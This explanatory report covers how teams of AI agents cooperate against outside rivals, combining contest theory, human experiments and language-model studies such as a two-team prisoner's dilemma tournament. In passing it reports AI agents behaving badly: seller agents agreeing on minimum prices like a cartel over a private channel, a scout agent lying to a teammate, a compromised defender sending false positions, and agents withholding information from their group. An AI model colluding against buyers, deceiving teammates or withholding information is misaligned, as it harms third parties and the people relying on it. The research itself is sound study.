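# How AI agents cooperate within a team when they face outside rivals

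## What it means for a team of AI agents to hold together against rivals

AI agents increasingly work in teams, and some of those teams face opponents, such as an intruder, a competing firm's agents, or the other side in a game. Research asks whether members of such a team act for the team, what makes them stop, and whether an opponent draws them together. Suppose four agents guard a region, and two of them chase the same intruder, leaving one side open for a second intruder to enter. The team has failed even though none of its members was selfish. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) simulates a guard of this kind in which each defender picks a task alone. Two or more defenders held the same task in 68% of checks, even on a faultless network.

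### Agents, teams and rivals

An agent is an AI system that chooses actions towards a goal. Most agents in this research are language models. In 2025 the software developer Simon Willison, after collecting 211 definitions from people on Twitter, defined such an agent as one that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model receives a description of the situation and writes a reply. A program turns the reply into an action, such as a search, a command or a move in a game, and the result goes back to the model for the next turn.

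A team is a set of agents that share a label, a goal or a payoff. Agents can share one of these without the others, which causes a lot of trouble. For example, two agents may both be labeled "blue" while only one of them benefits when blue wins. An outside rival is an agent or team whose gain is the team's loss.

In 2025 most teams were copies of one model, prompted to hand subtasks to each other. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that this would change. Teams have since grown very large. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a model to work as a small company of agents, reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents ran at once in the group that produced the final Navier–Stokes proof. An older weakness remains despite this growth. Agents use each other well as tools, sending a clear request and getting back a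 result, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that they struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals.

Cohesion is the extent to which members act for the team when acting for themselves would benefit them more. It is a matter of behaviour, so an agent that writes warmly about its teammates but keeps all its resources has shown no cohesion.

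Norms and coordination protocols can both support cohesion. A norm is a pattern of behaviour that members expect of each other and follow because others do, such as leaving a colleague's files alone. It loses its force once enough members ignore it. A coordination protocol is a set of fixed rules for what members tell each other and how they decide who does what, such as an auction in which the highest bidder takes the task. Ordinary software can run the auction, so the auction need not depend on what the agents expect of each other.

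### Three levels of payoff

Rivalry complicates cooperation, because helping one's team can mean harming others. In *Intergroup Conflict*, Bornstein (2002) distinguished the individual, the group and the collective as levels at which a choice can be rational, and called games with conflict both within and between teams "team games". In this report, the three levels are the agent, its team, and everyone including the rival, and a choice can benefit or harm each of them.

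The invented numbers below show how the effects of an act can differ between these levels, using two teams of three agents. Each row is one act by one agent, and the totals for its team and for both teams include the agent itself.

| One agent's act | The agent | Its team | Both teams |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pays 4 to fight for a prize; each member of its team gains 2 and each rival loses 2 | −2 | +2 | −4 |
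| Pays 4 to repair a network link that both teams use; all six agents gain 1 | −3 | −1 | +2 |
| Takes credit for a teammate's work; the agent gains 2 and the teammate loses 3 | +2 | −1 | −1 |

Fighting for the prize is loyal to one's team but wasteful for the two teams combined. If all three members of one team fight and the rivals do nothing, each fighter gives up 4, receives 6 and ends up 2 ahead, while each rival loses 6. If both teams fight, the gains and losses from the prize cancel, and all six agents end up 4 worse off than if nobody had fought. A designer who makes both teams more cohesive in this game therefore harms all six agents.

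When teams compete, the same act helps the agent's team and hurts the rival, so it does not show which effect the agent wanted. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*, separated these motives by giving human players two pools to pay into. One pool only helped the player's own side, while the other also harmed the opposing side. Contributing to either pool cost the player the same amount. Contributors mostly chose the pool that did not harm the opponents.

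In a pricing game that Anthropic ran, between three and eight language-model agents sold the same goods, each aiming to maximise its own profit. Once they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. This was successful cooperation among the sellers, but from a buyer's point of view it would be a cartel.

### Three games with payoffs

Experimenters usually study such conflicts in small games, in which each player picks from a short list of choices and the combination of choices fixes what everyone earns. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt each need only two players and two choices. These are the payoffs to one player, with typical numbers:

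| Own choice | Other player's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 4 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 3 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 3 |

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, defecting earns more than cooperating whatever the other player does. A player who defects earns 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both players defect for this reason, each earns 1, when each could have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

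When the game is repeated, cooperation can be the better choice because a partner can respond to a defection in later rounds. Suppose that the game continues with probability δ after every round, and that the partner cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. Steady cooperation earns 3 per round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting from the start earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more.

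Players in a repeated game lose their reason to cooperate if both know which round is the last. They have no future cooperation to protect in that round, so both defect. That gives them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Copies of one model can also defect together. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran with communication allowed, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which ruined their joint earnings.

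The public goods game extends the dilemma to larger teams. Each of n players starts with an endowment e and gives some amount c to a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a number m, larger than 1 and smaller than n, and splits it equally, so a player earns e − c + (m/n) × (everyone's contributions). *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation* (Barclay and Benard, 2020) used teams of three with m = 1.5, so each unit given returned 0.50 to every member, including the giver. If three players hold 10 units each and all give everything, each ends with 15. If one keeps its 10 and the other two give theirs, it ends with 20 and they end with 10 each. The player who gives nothing is free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving the other members to provide it.

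In a stag hunt, a player has no temptation to defect if it is sure the other will cooperate. Cooperating means hunting a stag, which takes both hunters, and defecting means catching a hare alone. A successful stag hunt gives each player 4, a hare gives 3, and hunting a stag alone gives nothing, so the stag is worth the risk only if the other player joins with a probability above 3/4. Larger teams need more confidence in each member. If a stag takes four hunters and each decides independently, every hunter must believe that each of the other three will join with a probability of about 91%, since the chance that all three join is then 0.91³, or roughly 0.75. A believable promise to join can therefore bring about cooperation without changing the payoffs, whereas in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma a self-interested player has no reason to keep a promise to cooperate.

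### Motive, allocation and trust

People who say a team lacks cohesion may mean that its members are unwilling to contribute, that nobody has decided who does what, or that members trust the wrong reports. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

Motive is the problem in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a survey, write the payoff of an agent with mixed motives as

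u = α × (own payoff) + (1 − α) × (team payoff),

where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures self-interest. In the three-player public goods game above, giving one unit costs the giver 0.50 on balance and raises the team's total by 0.50. If the team payoff is that total, an agent gives when α is below 1/2 and keeps its money when α is above it. A designer can try to lower α, for instance with a team reward, a training signal or payoff that depends on the team's result and not on the individual's. Or the designer can leave α alone and use fines and transfers to make selfish choices pay less.

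Most of the cases that follow bear on motive. They include a formal model of two teams competing for one prize, a prisoner's dilemma tournament between teams of language models, experiments on agents that favour those who share their label, a model of defenders who each protect their own targets, and games with unenforced alliances or binding contracts. Agents with incompatible orders on one server belong here too, although they clash because of their instructions rather than greed. Such clashes may be uncommon while one person directs all the agents on a job, which is how businesses still use AI, according to *The Organizational AI Gap*, an essay on AI in companies from the newsletter One Useful Thing. They should become more common as agents with different owners meet.

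Allocation can fail even when every member wants the team to win, as it did for the four guards. Copies of one model are especially prone to this because they tend to have the same idea at the same time. When Anthropic started 30 agents together on building a game, 18 of them created a branch of the code with the same name. Communication can help. In another Anthropic experiment, 45 agents with identical prompts and a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, and they built their own tools and learned to specialise. When the agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws over 27 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), while agents that worked separately on assigned parts of the code found 21 over 6.5 million.

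That comparison overstates the forum's advantage, because about half of the 266 flaws were outside the core directories that the separate agents were told to search. Inside those directories, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the forum mostly changed where the agents searched. The main evidence on allocation comes from the perimeter-defence experiment and the model trained on team rewards.

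Trust means deciding whose reports to rely on. Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent had no warning that a scout might lie, but it could have caught the liar by comparing overlapping reports. When the lies were more frequent, accuracy stayed near 85% for Claude Mythos 5 but fell to about 62% for the weaker Sonnet models.

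A companion experiment required agents to trust their teammates. Four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, and the facts that pointed to the right one were scattered among them. Teams of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and teams of the other models between 17% and 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. More suspicion would help a team against the lying scout but hurt it here, where it needs to believe a lone dissenter. Human institutions such as reputations, courts and peer review help people decide whom to believe, and Anthropic notes that agents have no equivalents yet. Trust also matters in the perimeter-defence experiment, where one version includes a compromised defender that sends its teammates false positions, and in the games where agents must decide whether to believe an ally's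 promise.

### Rivals and disasters

The idea that an outside enemy unites a team is old. *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* (Weisel and Zultan, 2021) traces it to the sociologist William Graham Sumner, who wrote over a century ago that "the exigencies of war with outsiders are what makes peace inside". A team can also face threats that are not agents, such as floods or epidemics. A rival differs from these because it gains when the team loses, may be deterred by a show of strength, and can change its plans in response to the team's defence.

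Barclay and Benard tested whether people respond differently to a threat from rivals than to one without rivals when the incentives are the same. Their 120 participants played 20 rounds in teams of three. Every round carried a random risk that the team would fail and lose its earnings from that round and the previous one, and each unit given to the pot cut the risk by half a percentage point. Half of the teams read that failure meant losing out to rival businesses, and the other half read that it meant running out of money in an uncertain economy. The two sets of instructions differed in fewer than 6% of their words, and neither group faced an actual rival. People who read about rivals gave about 7 percentage points more of their endowment. The gap seemed to shrink as the threat grew, though the statistical support is borderline. An earlier experiment by other researchers, with a sharp and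 known target, had found no difference between the two kinds of threat.

So for people, the mere mention of a rival seems to have a modest effect. A real rival usually changes the payoffs as well. If agents cooperate more after an experimenter adds an opposing team, the cause may be the rivalry or the larger reward for cooperating, and only a comparison that holds the payoffs fixed can separate the two. Some of the cases, including the model trained on team rewards and the agents on one server, have no outside rival. They can show how a team works or breaks down, but not how rivalry affects it.

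### From small games to deployed systems

Results from small games do not carry over to deployed systems without further argument. Barclay and Benard defend laboratory games as tests of a principle that should hold elsewhere if the same incentives apply. For language models, this defence also requires that the agents were responding to those incentives in the game.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, give reason to doubt it. They had six copies of a model face a shared disaster with no rival. Each copy started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining savings with probability p. Contributing equally to reach 120 leaves each copy with 20 units, while giving nothing leaves each with 40 × (1 − p) on average. The team therefore does better by giving nothing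 whenever p is below 1/2.

Four of the five models tested contributed roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and a contribution could only lose money. Several models correctly identified, in separate questions, which plan earned more at a given risk, but their contributions hardly changed. A prompt stating that only the agent's own payoff mattered reduced contributions at zero risk for most models. Testing these teams only at high risk would have made them appear to respond sensibly to danger.

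*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found that cooperation depends on the scale of the payoffs, although multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number does not change the best choice for a player who maximises average earnings. Deployed agents can also write to their teammates, change their files or lock them out of a machine, and a game that offers only "cooperate" and "defect" cannot show which of these they would do.

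## A model of two teams competing for one prize

Economists model rivalry between teams as a contest in which both teams spend effort to win a prize and neither gets its effort back. The standard model is simple enough that one can calculate how much a team loses from free-riding and what happens when both teams stop it.

Let X_A and X_B be the total effort of teams A and B. Team A wins with probability

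p_A = X_A / (X_A + X_B).

This formula is a contest success function, which converts both teams' efforts into each team's chance of winning. A team that puts in three times as much effort as its rival wins 75% of the time, and if neither team puts in any, each has an even chance. *Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015) organises its review of experiments around a more general version that raises both efforts to a power r. When r is 1, the contest works like a lottery in which each unit of effort is one ticket. As r grows, a small lead in effort gives a team a larger advantage, until the team that puts in more effort is certain to win.

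### United teams and free-riders

Suppose that the prize is worth V, that the n members of the winning team split it equally, and that each unit of effort costs 1 to the member who makes it. A member of team A who contributes x expects to earn

(V/n) × X_A / (X_A + X_B) − x.

Extra effort raises the team's chance of winning at the rate X_B / (X_A + X_B)². A member who counts only its own share therefore keeps adding effort until the gain from a little more equals its cost:

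(V/n) × X_B / (X_A + X_B)² = 1.

A united team counts the whole prize, so its condition has V in place of V/n. Each team spends V/4 when both are united and V/(4n) when the members of both free-ride. If A's members free-ride and B is united, the two conditions imply that B spends n times as much as A. Team A then spends V/(n + 1)² and wins with probability 1/(n + 1).

The results below are for a prize of 120 and teams of three. A team's net gain is its expected prize minus what its members spend.

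| Team A | Team B | A spends | B spends | A wins | A's net gain | B's net gain |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Free-riding | Free-riding | 10 | 10 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Free-riding | United | 7.5 | 22.5 | 25% | 22.5 | 67.5 |
| United | United | 30 | 30 | 50% | 30 | 30 |

When members of both teams free-ride, another unit of effort would raise a team's chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points. That increase is worth 3 to the team but only 1 to the member who provides the effort, so that member has no reason to add more. This condition determines the team's total effort but not how the members divide it, so one member might provide all 10 units while the other two provide none.

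A team gains by uniting whatever its rival does. Its net gain rises from 50 to 67.5 against free-riders and from 22.5 to 30 against a united team. But if both teams unite, each again has a 50% chance of winning, combined spending triples from 20 to 60, and each team nets 30 instead of 50. The teams therefore face a prisoner's dilemma in which uniting is the equivalent of defecting. *Collective Rent Dissipation* (Nitzan, 1991) studies a possible advantage of free-riding, which is that it reduces the amount rivals waste on fighting over a fixed prize.

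The model counts all effort as a loss, but how much is actually wasted depends on the contest. Two teams of lobbyists fighting over a subsidy produce little of value to anyone else, whereas two research teams racing for a patent may make useful discoveries along the way.

The model also predicts that large teams do badly, because each member's share of the prize is smaller. If a team of six free-riders faces a team of three, the larger team spends half as much as the smaller one and wins only a third of the time. Economists call this prediction the group-size paradox, and it is the model's clearest failure. Sheremeta reports that larger teams were more likely to win in every experiment on the question, even where the theory predicted the opposite.

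### When members also fight each other

In the models so far, the worst a team member does is put in too little effort. Teammates may also fight over how to divide the prize, and they then have to split their effort between that fight and the one with the other team. *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts* (Münster 2004) models people who each divide one unit of time between producing output, fighting the other team for a larger share of the total output, and fighting their own teammates for a larger share of what the team gets.

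Two numbers describe the conflicts. Call them I for the inside contest and O for the outside one. Each is the product of how decisive the contest is (the power r above) and how much of the output people can fight over, as opposed to dividing it equally by rule. With two teams of n members, and output that simply equals the time spent on production, the average member's time divides as follows:

- infighting: 2(n − 1)I / D
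- outside fighting: O / D
- production: 1 / D

where D = 2(n − 1)I + O + 1. For two teams of three, this gives:

| Inside contest (I) | Outside contest (O) | Infighting | Outside fighting | Production |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 4 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

When the outside contest becomes four times as decisive, infighting drops from two thirds of members' time to four ninths. Münster calls this the group cohesion effect. It requires no loyalty or leader, since every member is still maximising its own income. Yet each member's income falls by a third, because the teams are evenly matched and get equal shares of a smaller output.

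The last row of the table shows the same mechanism in reverse. When the contest inside the team is milder, members have more time and spend some of it fighting the other team. Production rises too, so they are better off despite the extra outside conflict. Münster notes that the evidence for this reversed effect in real groups is much more doubtful than the evidence for the original one.

The cohesion effect disappears if the prize is fixed and members can buy as much effort as they like at a constant price. In the worked example with a prize of 120, each team then spends 10 on the outside contest, as the free-riders did, and another 40 on infighting. Making the outside contest more decisive changes the 10 but not the 40. The effect arises in the time-budget version because fighting outsiders reduces production. When production is low, taking another hour from it for infighting removes a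 larger fraction of it, so members have more reason to stop fighting each other. With a fixed prize, the price of infighting stays the same however intense the outside contest is.

In Münster's model, the proverb that an outside enemy unites a group holds when fighting uses up a scarce resource that members also need for production, but not when each contest in effect has its own resources.

### Choosing a war to keep the peace

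*War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside* (Münster and Staal, 2011) reached a stronger result by changing who decides. Each team first decides collectively how much every member must put into the outside fight. Each member then decides how to divide what they have left between production and infighting. In both the outside fight and the infighting, success depends on the difference between the sides' efforts rather than their ratio, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued is closer to how warfare works.

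In equilibrium, teammates do not fight each other. Suppose there are two teams of three, each member has one unit of resources, and the decisiveness of both contests is 1. Once the six members have put a total of 1.5 units into production, any further unit earns its owner more in infighting, so everything left over goes there. A team that foresees this can take those leftover resources from its members and spend them on the outside fight, which gains it a larger share of the output without reducing production. Both teams do this until each member is spending three quarters of its resources on the outside fight and the remaining quarter on production.

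Each member ends up with an income of 0.25. If the teams could not fight each other, production would still be 1.5 units, infighting would consume the rest, and each member would still have 0.25. Fighting between the teams thus completely replaces infighting without changing anyone's income. With no fighting of either kind, each member would have 1.

In this case, if members become better able to take from each other, the only effect is more fighting between the teams. Each team has to use up more resources on that fight to prevent conflict among its own members, even when it has little to gain from the rival.

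Whether the team decides collectively matters less than one might expect. Münster and Staal also let each member choose its own contribution to the outside fight. A member who holds back resources then puts more of them into production than its teammates do, but its share within the team stays the same and the team's share of the total falls. Members therefore have no reason to free-ride, and the same outcome remains an equilibrium, unless fighting takes up more than about 80% of all resources. Above that level, the equilibrium may fail, because if a slightly larger effort is enough to seize nearly everything the team has, a member does better to save its resources for fighting its teammates. Infighting returns when shares within the team are very insecure and the team cannot make its members contribute.

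Münster and Staal illustrate the theory with the Arab conquests of the 7th century, the Falklands War and the genocide in Rwanda. Historians have linked each to internal conflict, but these examples don't test the theory. Scholars still disagree about whether governments start wars to quiet trouble at home.

### The order of the fights

Between 1931 and 1937, as Japan took over parts of northern China, the Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek concentrated on fighting the Communists. His principle was to pacify the country before resisting the invader. After 1937, he and the Communists agreed on a truce to fight Japan together. *On the Relative Sequencing of Internal and External Rent-Seeking Contests* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2024) compares such choices about which contest to fight first, using the fixed-prize model. It assumes that a team will lose the prize if it puts off the outside contest and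 its rival does not.

In their model a single member finally takes the whole prize. With two teams of three and a prize of 120, the orders compare as follows:

- **Inside first.** The members of each team spend 20 on choosing a champion, and the two champions then spend 30 each. The total is 100.
- **Both at once.** Each team spends 40 inside and 10 outside, which also comes to 100.
- **Outside first.** Each team spends only 3.33 on the outside contest. The winning team's members then spend 80 fighting over the prize, for a total of 86.67.

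Waste is lowest when both teams fight each other first and postpone their infighting, because members who expect to lose most of the prize to infighting have little reason to fight hard for it. That weak incentive also makes this order unstable when each team chooses its own. Everyone benefits if both teams postpone their infighting, but if one postpones it while the other fights on both fronts at once, the second team spends three times as much on the outside contest and wins 75% of the time. The only equilibrium is for both teams to fight on both fronts at once, which ties for the most wasteful result.

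### Sharing the prize by contribution

An obvious remedy for free-riding is to pay members for what they put in. Nitzan's sharing rule mixes this with equal division. If the team wins, a member who contributed x receives the fraction

α/n + (1 − α) × x/X_A

of the prize. With α = 1 everyone gets the same, and with α = 0 the team divides the whole prize in proportion to effort.

In the worked example, if both teams use the same rule, each spends 50 − 40α. With equal division (α = 1), each team spends 10, the same as when its members free-ride. With division by effort (α = 0), each team spends 50, more than the 30 a united team would spend, because members now work partly to take shares from each other. The six players together then spend 100 to compete for a prize of 120. They spent the same total when they fought openly inside their teams, but now all of the effort goes into the contest between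 teams. With an even mix (α = 1/2), each team spends 30, as a united team would.

A team that cared only about its members' welfare should therefore avoid the most competitive rule. Yet Nitzan and Ueda report in *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests* that in earlier models where rivals could see each other's rules, the teams usually chose to share the whole prize by effort. A visible rule affects the rival as well as the members, because the rival can infer from it how hard the team will fight. In the example, each team nets 10 if both share the whole prize by effort, compared with 50 under equal division.

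Nitzan and Ueda doubt that a team can rely on the rule its rival announces, because the rival could quietly switch to another, so they assume the rules are secret. Each team then picks the rule that is best for its members given the effort it expects from the other side. In the worked example, that rule is the even mix, which gives a net gain of 30. In their wider model, where teams differ in size and efficiency, the team more likely to win divides the prize more evenly. A successful team's equal sharing is therefore poor evidence that equal sharing made it successful, since the team may be strong enough to win even while sharing equally.

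*Rent-seeking with non-identical sharing rules* (1991) reports that no equilibrium exists if one team shares the prize purely equally and the other purely by effort. The worked example has no equilibrium in which both teams compete, but it does have an outcome in which the equal sharers contribute nothing. The three members of the other team still spend 80 in total, competing with each other for shares of a prize their team is certain to win.

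All of this assumes the team can measure what each member contributed. If it cannot, members will put their effort into whatever the team does measure.

### What people do in team contests

People in experiments cooperate with their teams far more than the model predicts. In a 1993 field experiment that Sheremeta describes, Erev and colleagues paid people to pick oranges. Some earned money for their own oranges, some shared their team's earnings equally, and some were on teams that competed for a bonus. The pickers produced 35% more in the competition, and their output tended to rise over time there and fall under the other two schemes. The bonus may account for part of that increase.

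Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010) ran a laboratory version of the contest in *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*. They used the lottery rule to compare contests between individuals with contests between teams of four. Each team member chose how much money to put into the contest, and the team's effort was the sum. In one version, members could also punish a teammate by paying to reduce that teammate's earnings.

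The theory predicts that if players are self-interested, each side spends a quarter of the prize, whether it is a person or a team. Team size makes no difference because every member of a winning team receives the full prize v, so v replaces V/n in the condition above. In the experiment, individuals spent more than predicted, and teams spent much more than individuals. According to Sheremeta, spending in this experiment and a similar one was up to five times the prediction, with very little free-riding, and many later studies have found the same pattern.

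Loyalty to the team cannot account for all of the overspending. A perfectly united team of four would value a win at 4v and spend v, which is four times the prediction for self-interested members. Teams at the top of the range spent more than was best even for the team as a whole. This may be partly because people overspend in contests generally. Across 30 experiments with individuals competing alone, Sheremeta found median overspending of 72%. People may overspend because they enjoy winning, make mistakes, or want to earn more than their opponent.

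People also contribute more than self-interest predicts in public goods games without a rival, and they may carry that habit into a team contest. Another possible explanation is parochial altruism, which combines generosity towards insiders with hostility towards outsiders. Some evolutionary biologists think it developed through competition between groups. Sheremeta considers the evidence for it mixed. Most studies find the generosity, but hostility is less common, as it was in the experiment by Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv.

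Abbink and colleagues found that teams spent even more on the conflict when their members could punish each other. If players were selfish, punishment would have made no difference, because nobody would pay to punish anyone and the threat would be empty. In a public goods game, this pressure to contribute can make the whole team richer, but in a contest between two equally disciplined teams, the extra contributions cancel out. Members then spend more on the fight, and on punishment as well, without improving their chance of winning.

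## Language models in a two-team prisoner's dilemma tournament

Some theorists think people evolved to cooperate because their groups competed with other groups, and others think it was because they kept meeting the same partners. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, argue that neither process works reliably alone but that the two work well together. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, looked for the same pattern in language models by having two teams of three play a prisoner's dilemma tournament. Two of the three models they tested cooperated most when they met both teammates and rivals. But the instructions changed along with the opponents, so rivalry may not be the reason.

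### Why repetition and rivalry may need each other

Efferson and colleagues simulated populations of 40 groups with 24 members each. The first player passes any part of an endowment to a partner, who receives double that amount. The partner then passes back any part of a separate endowment, which is also doubled. If each endowment is worth 1, the players end with 2 each when both give everything and 1 each when both give nothing, but in a single game the second player always does better by keeping everything. Over the generations, strategies that earn more become more common, mutations introduce new ones, and some members move between groups.

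A strategy consists of a first transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's last transfer. Escalators give more than they received, so two of them end up giving everything. De-escalators give less than they received, so two of them end up giving nothing. Ambiguous reciprocators give more than they received after a small transfer and less after a large one, so two of them settle at an intermediate level.

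When members played repeatedly within their own group and the groups did not compete, escalators often took over, but they never lasted. Once everyone gives everything, it hardly matters how an escalator would treat a partner who gives little, so that part of the strategy drifts at random. In an invented example, escalators give 40% of their endowment after receiving nothing and all of it after receiving everything, rising linearly in between. An ambiguous reciprocator that gives 20% and 80% in the same situations eventually earns about 1.94 per game against them, less than the 2 that escalators earn with each other. If the 40% drifts up to 60%, the ambiguous reciprocator earns about 2.05 and can spread. De-escalators later displace the ambiguous reciprocators, and cooperation collapses. In the simulations, cooperation survived only when ambiguous strategies were excluded.

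Competition between groups was little better at producing cooperation when members played each partner only once. Cooperation evolved only when few members moved between groups, the outcome of a competition depended very strongly on which group was richer, and members moved before playing rather than after. Members who moved after playing took their gains with them, so a cooperative group lost its advantage just before it had to compete.

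When repeated play and group competition were combined, cooperation evolved under a much wider range of conditions. Repeated play let cooperation take hold within a group, and competition then favoured the groups where it had survived. Small differences between groups were enough, accounting for only about 4–7% of the total variation in strategies. Where the combination succeeded, members escalated cooperation with insiders and de-escalated it with outsiders. Efferson and colleagues call the effect super-additive because it exceeds the sum of the two processes' separate effects.

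They compared this prediction with the behaviour of about 140 people from the Ngenika and the Perepka, two groups living about 30 km apart in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. Each player received 5 kina, roughly half a good day's wage for a labourer, and played the game once with an anonymous partner whose group they knew. First movers gave much more to partners from their own group. Second movers escalated with insiders and de-escalated with outsiders. Only the combined model reliably predicted this pattern.

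The experiment did not vary the amount of competition, and nobody in either group remembered any hostility between the two. It is evidence about the history that shaped people's habits but does not show what happens when a team gains a rival.

### The tournament

Each of Tonini and Galke's tournaments used six copies of one model. They compared three conditions:

| Condition | Matches between teammates | Matches between rivals | Goal in the prompt |
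|---|---:|---:|---|
| Repeated play | No teams; all 15 pairs play | No teams | Highest personal score |
| Group competition | 0 | 9 | Highest group score |
| Both | 6 | 9 | Highest group and personal score |

A match lasted several rounds, and either player could end it early. Each agent had a limited number of rounds for the whole tournament, too few to play every match to its full length. The prompt called the two choices "action_a" and "action_b" so that the models would not simply react to the words "cooperate" and "defect". Every five rounds, the model drafted a long-term plan, criticised it and revised it.

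In the first round of each match, the prompt hid the opponent's name and team. Tonini and Galke used this round to measure how agents treat strangers. They ran each condition five times with each of three small open models, Qwen3 14b, Phi4 reasoning and Cogito 14b. The models cooperated at these rates:

| Model | Rounds counted | Repeated play | Group competition | Both |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
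| Qwen3 | All | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 | All | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | All | 50% | 59% | 55% |
| Qwen3 | First of each match | 27% | 26% | 39% |
| Phi4 | First of each match | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Cogito | First of each match | 61% | 71% | 65% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 fit the hypothesis on both measures, but Cogito cooperated most under group competition, where it played only against rivals. Tonini and Galke suggest that Cogito did not understand the game well, because it gave the least accurate answers to questions about the rules, the state of play and its opponent's behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and one exception among only three models weakens the evidence for the hypothesis.

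Their test of "super-additive" cooperation is also weaker than the original definition, which requires the combined condition to produce more cooperation than the other two conditions added together. They only checked that it produced more than either one. Over all rounds, Phi4 meets the original definition, with 43% cooperation in the combined condition against a sum of 34%, but Qwen3 does not, with 32% against 45%. Neither model meets it in the first rounds. Adding the rates may not suit language models, because they might cooperate somewhat even without repetition or rivalry, and the tournament has no condition to measure that baseline.

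The tournament also differs from the theory in that the agents' strategies did not evolve over generations, although their plans changed during play. Unlike the theory's ambiguous reciprocators, the agents could not give a middling amount, because they had only two choices per round. In *Super-Additive Cooperation*, the working-paper version of their article, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2022) explain that without ambiguous strategies, players quickly reach full cooperation or full defection, much as in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In the theory, group competition supports cooperation by protecting it from those strategies, so if competition made the language models more cooperative, it probably did so in some other way.

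### What the instructions already recommend

The prompt used the typical prisoner's dilemma payoffs given earlier: 3 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 against 0 if only one defects. In a match between teammates, both players' points count towards the team's score. In a match between rivals, only one player's do. The team therefore earns:

| The agent | The other player | Team's points if the other is a teammate | Team's points if the other is a rival |
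|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 6 | 3 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 5 | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 5 |
| Defects | Defects | 2 | 1 |

An agent that wants to maximize its team's score should cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does, because cooperating adds 1 point to the team's total if the teammate cooperates and 3 if the teammate defects. An agent with this goal therefore faces no dilemma with its teammate, even without a rival team. In the contest model, members free-ride because they count only their own share of the prize, whereas this prompt tells agents to count the team's whole score.

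The goal in the combined condition is less clear because it also includes a high personal score. An agent that cares mostly about the team, with a weight on its own payoff (α in the earlier formula for mixed motives) below 1/3, will still always cooperate with teammates. An agent that weighs the two goals equally does better in a single round by defecting against a teammate who cooperates and cooperating with one who defects. The prompt does not specify how to balance the goals, so models may have balanced them differently.

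The mix of opponents also affects the overall cooperation rate. Under group competition, agents played no matches against teammates, so the rate could not measure loyalty to the team. In the combined condition, 6 of the 15 matches were between teammates. If all matches were equally long and agents treated rivals exactly as they did under group competition, Phi4 would reach its overall rate of 43% by cooperating with teammates 88% of the time, and Qwen3 would reach its 32% by doing so about 46% of the time. Tonini and Galke find that the increase came mainly from matches between teammates, most of all for Phi4.

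This calculation does not work for Cogito because it would imply that Cogito cooperated less with teammates than with rivals, when it cooperated slightly more with teammates. Cogito must have treated rivals differently in the two conditions. Matches could also differ in length because players were free to leave, so the figures for Phi4 and Qwen3 are only illustrations.

Tonini and Galke interpret the extra cooperation between teammates as a response to an external enemy. But the combined condition adds both a rival team and a team goal to repeated play, and no condition has a team goal without a rival. Agents that simply follow the instruction to raise the team's score would produce the same result.

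The payoff table printed in the paper differs from the one in the prompt. The paper's table gives a lone cooperator −1 instead of 0, and two defectors 0 each instead of 1. The agents evidently received the prompt's version, because a sample match record in the prompt uses the scores 0 and 5. The argument holds with either table, but the paper's makes cooperation even more attractive for the team, since two teammates would together earn 6 points if both cooperate, 4 if only one does and 0 if neither does.

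The team goal alone might not have been enough. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight language models on tasks for which agents needed information from each other. The agents were told to maximise the group's total revenue, faced no rival team, and lost nothing by sharing information, but some of the models still withheld it. A rival might therefore motivate such agents in a way that the instruction does not.

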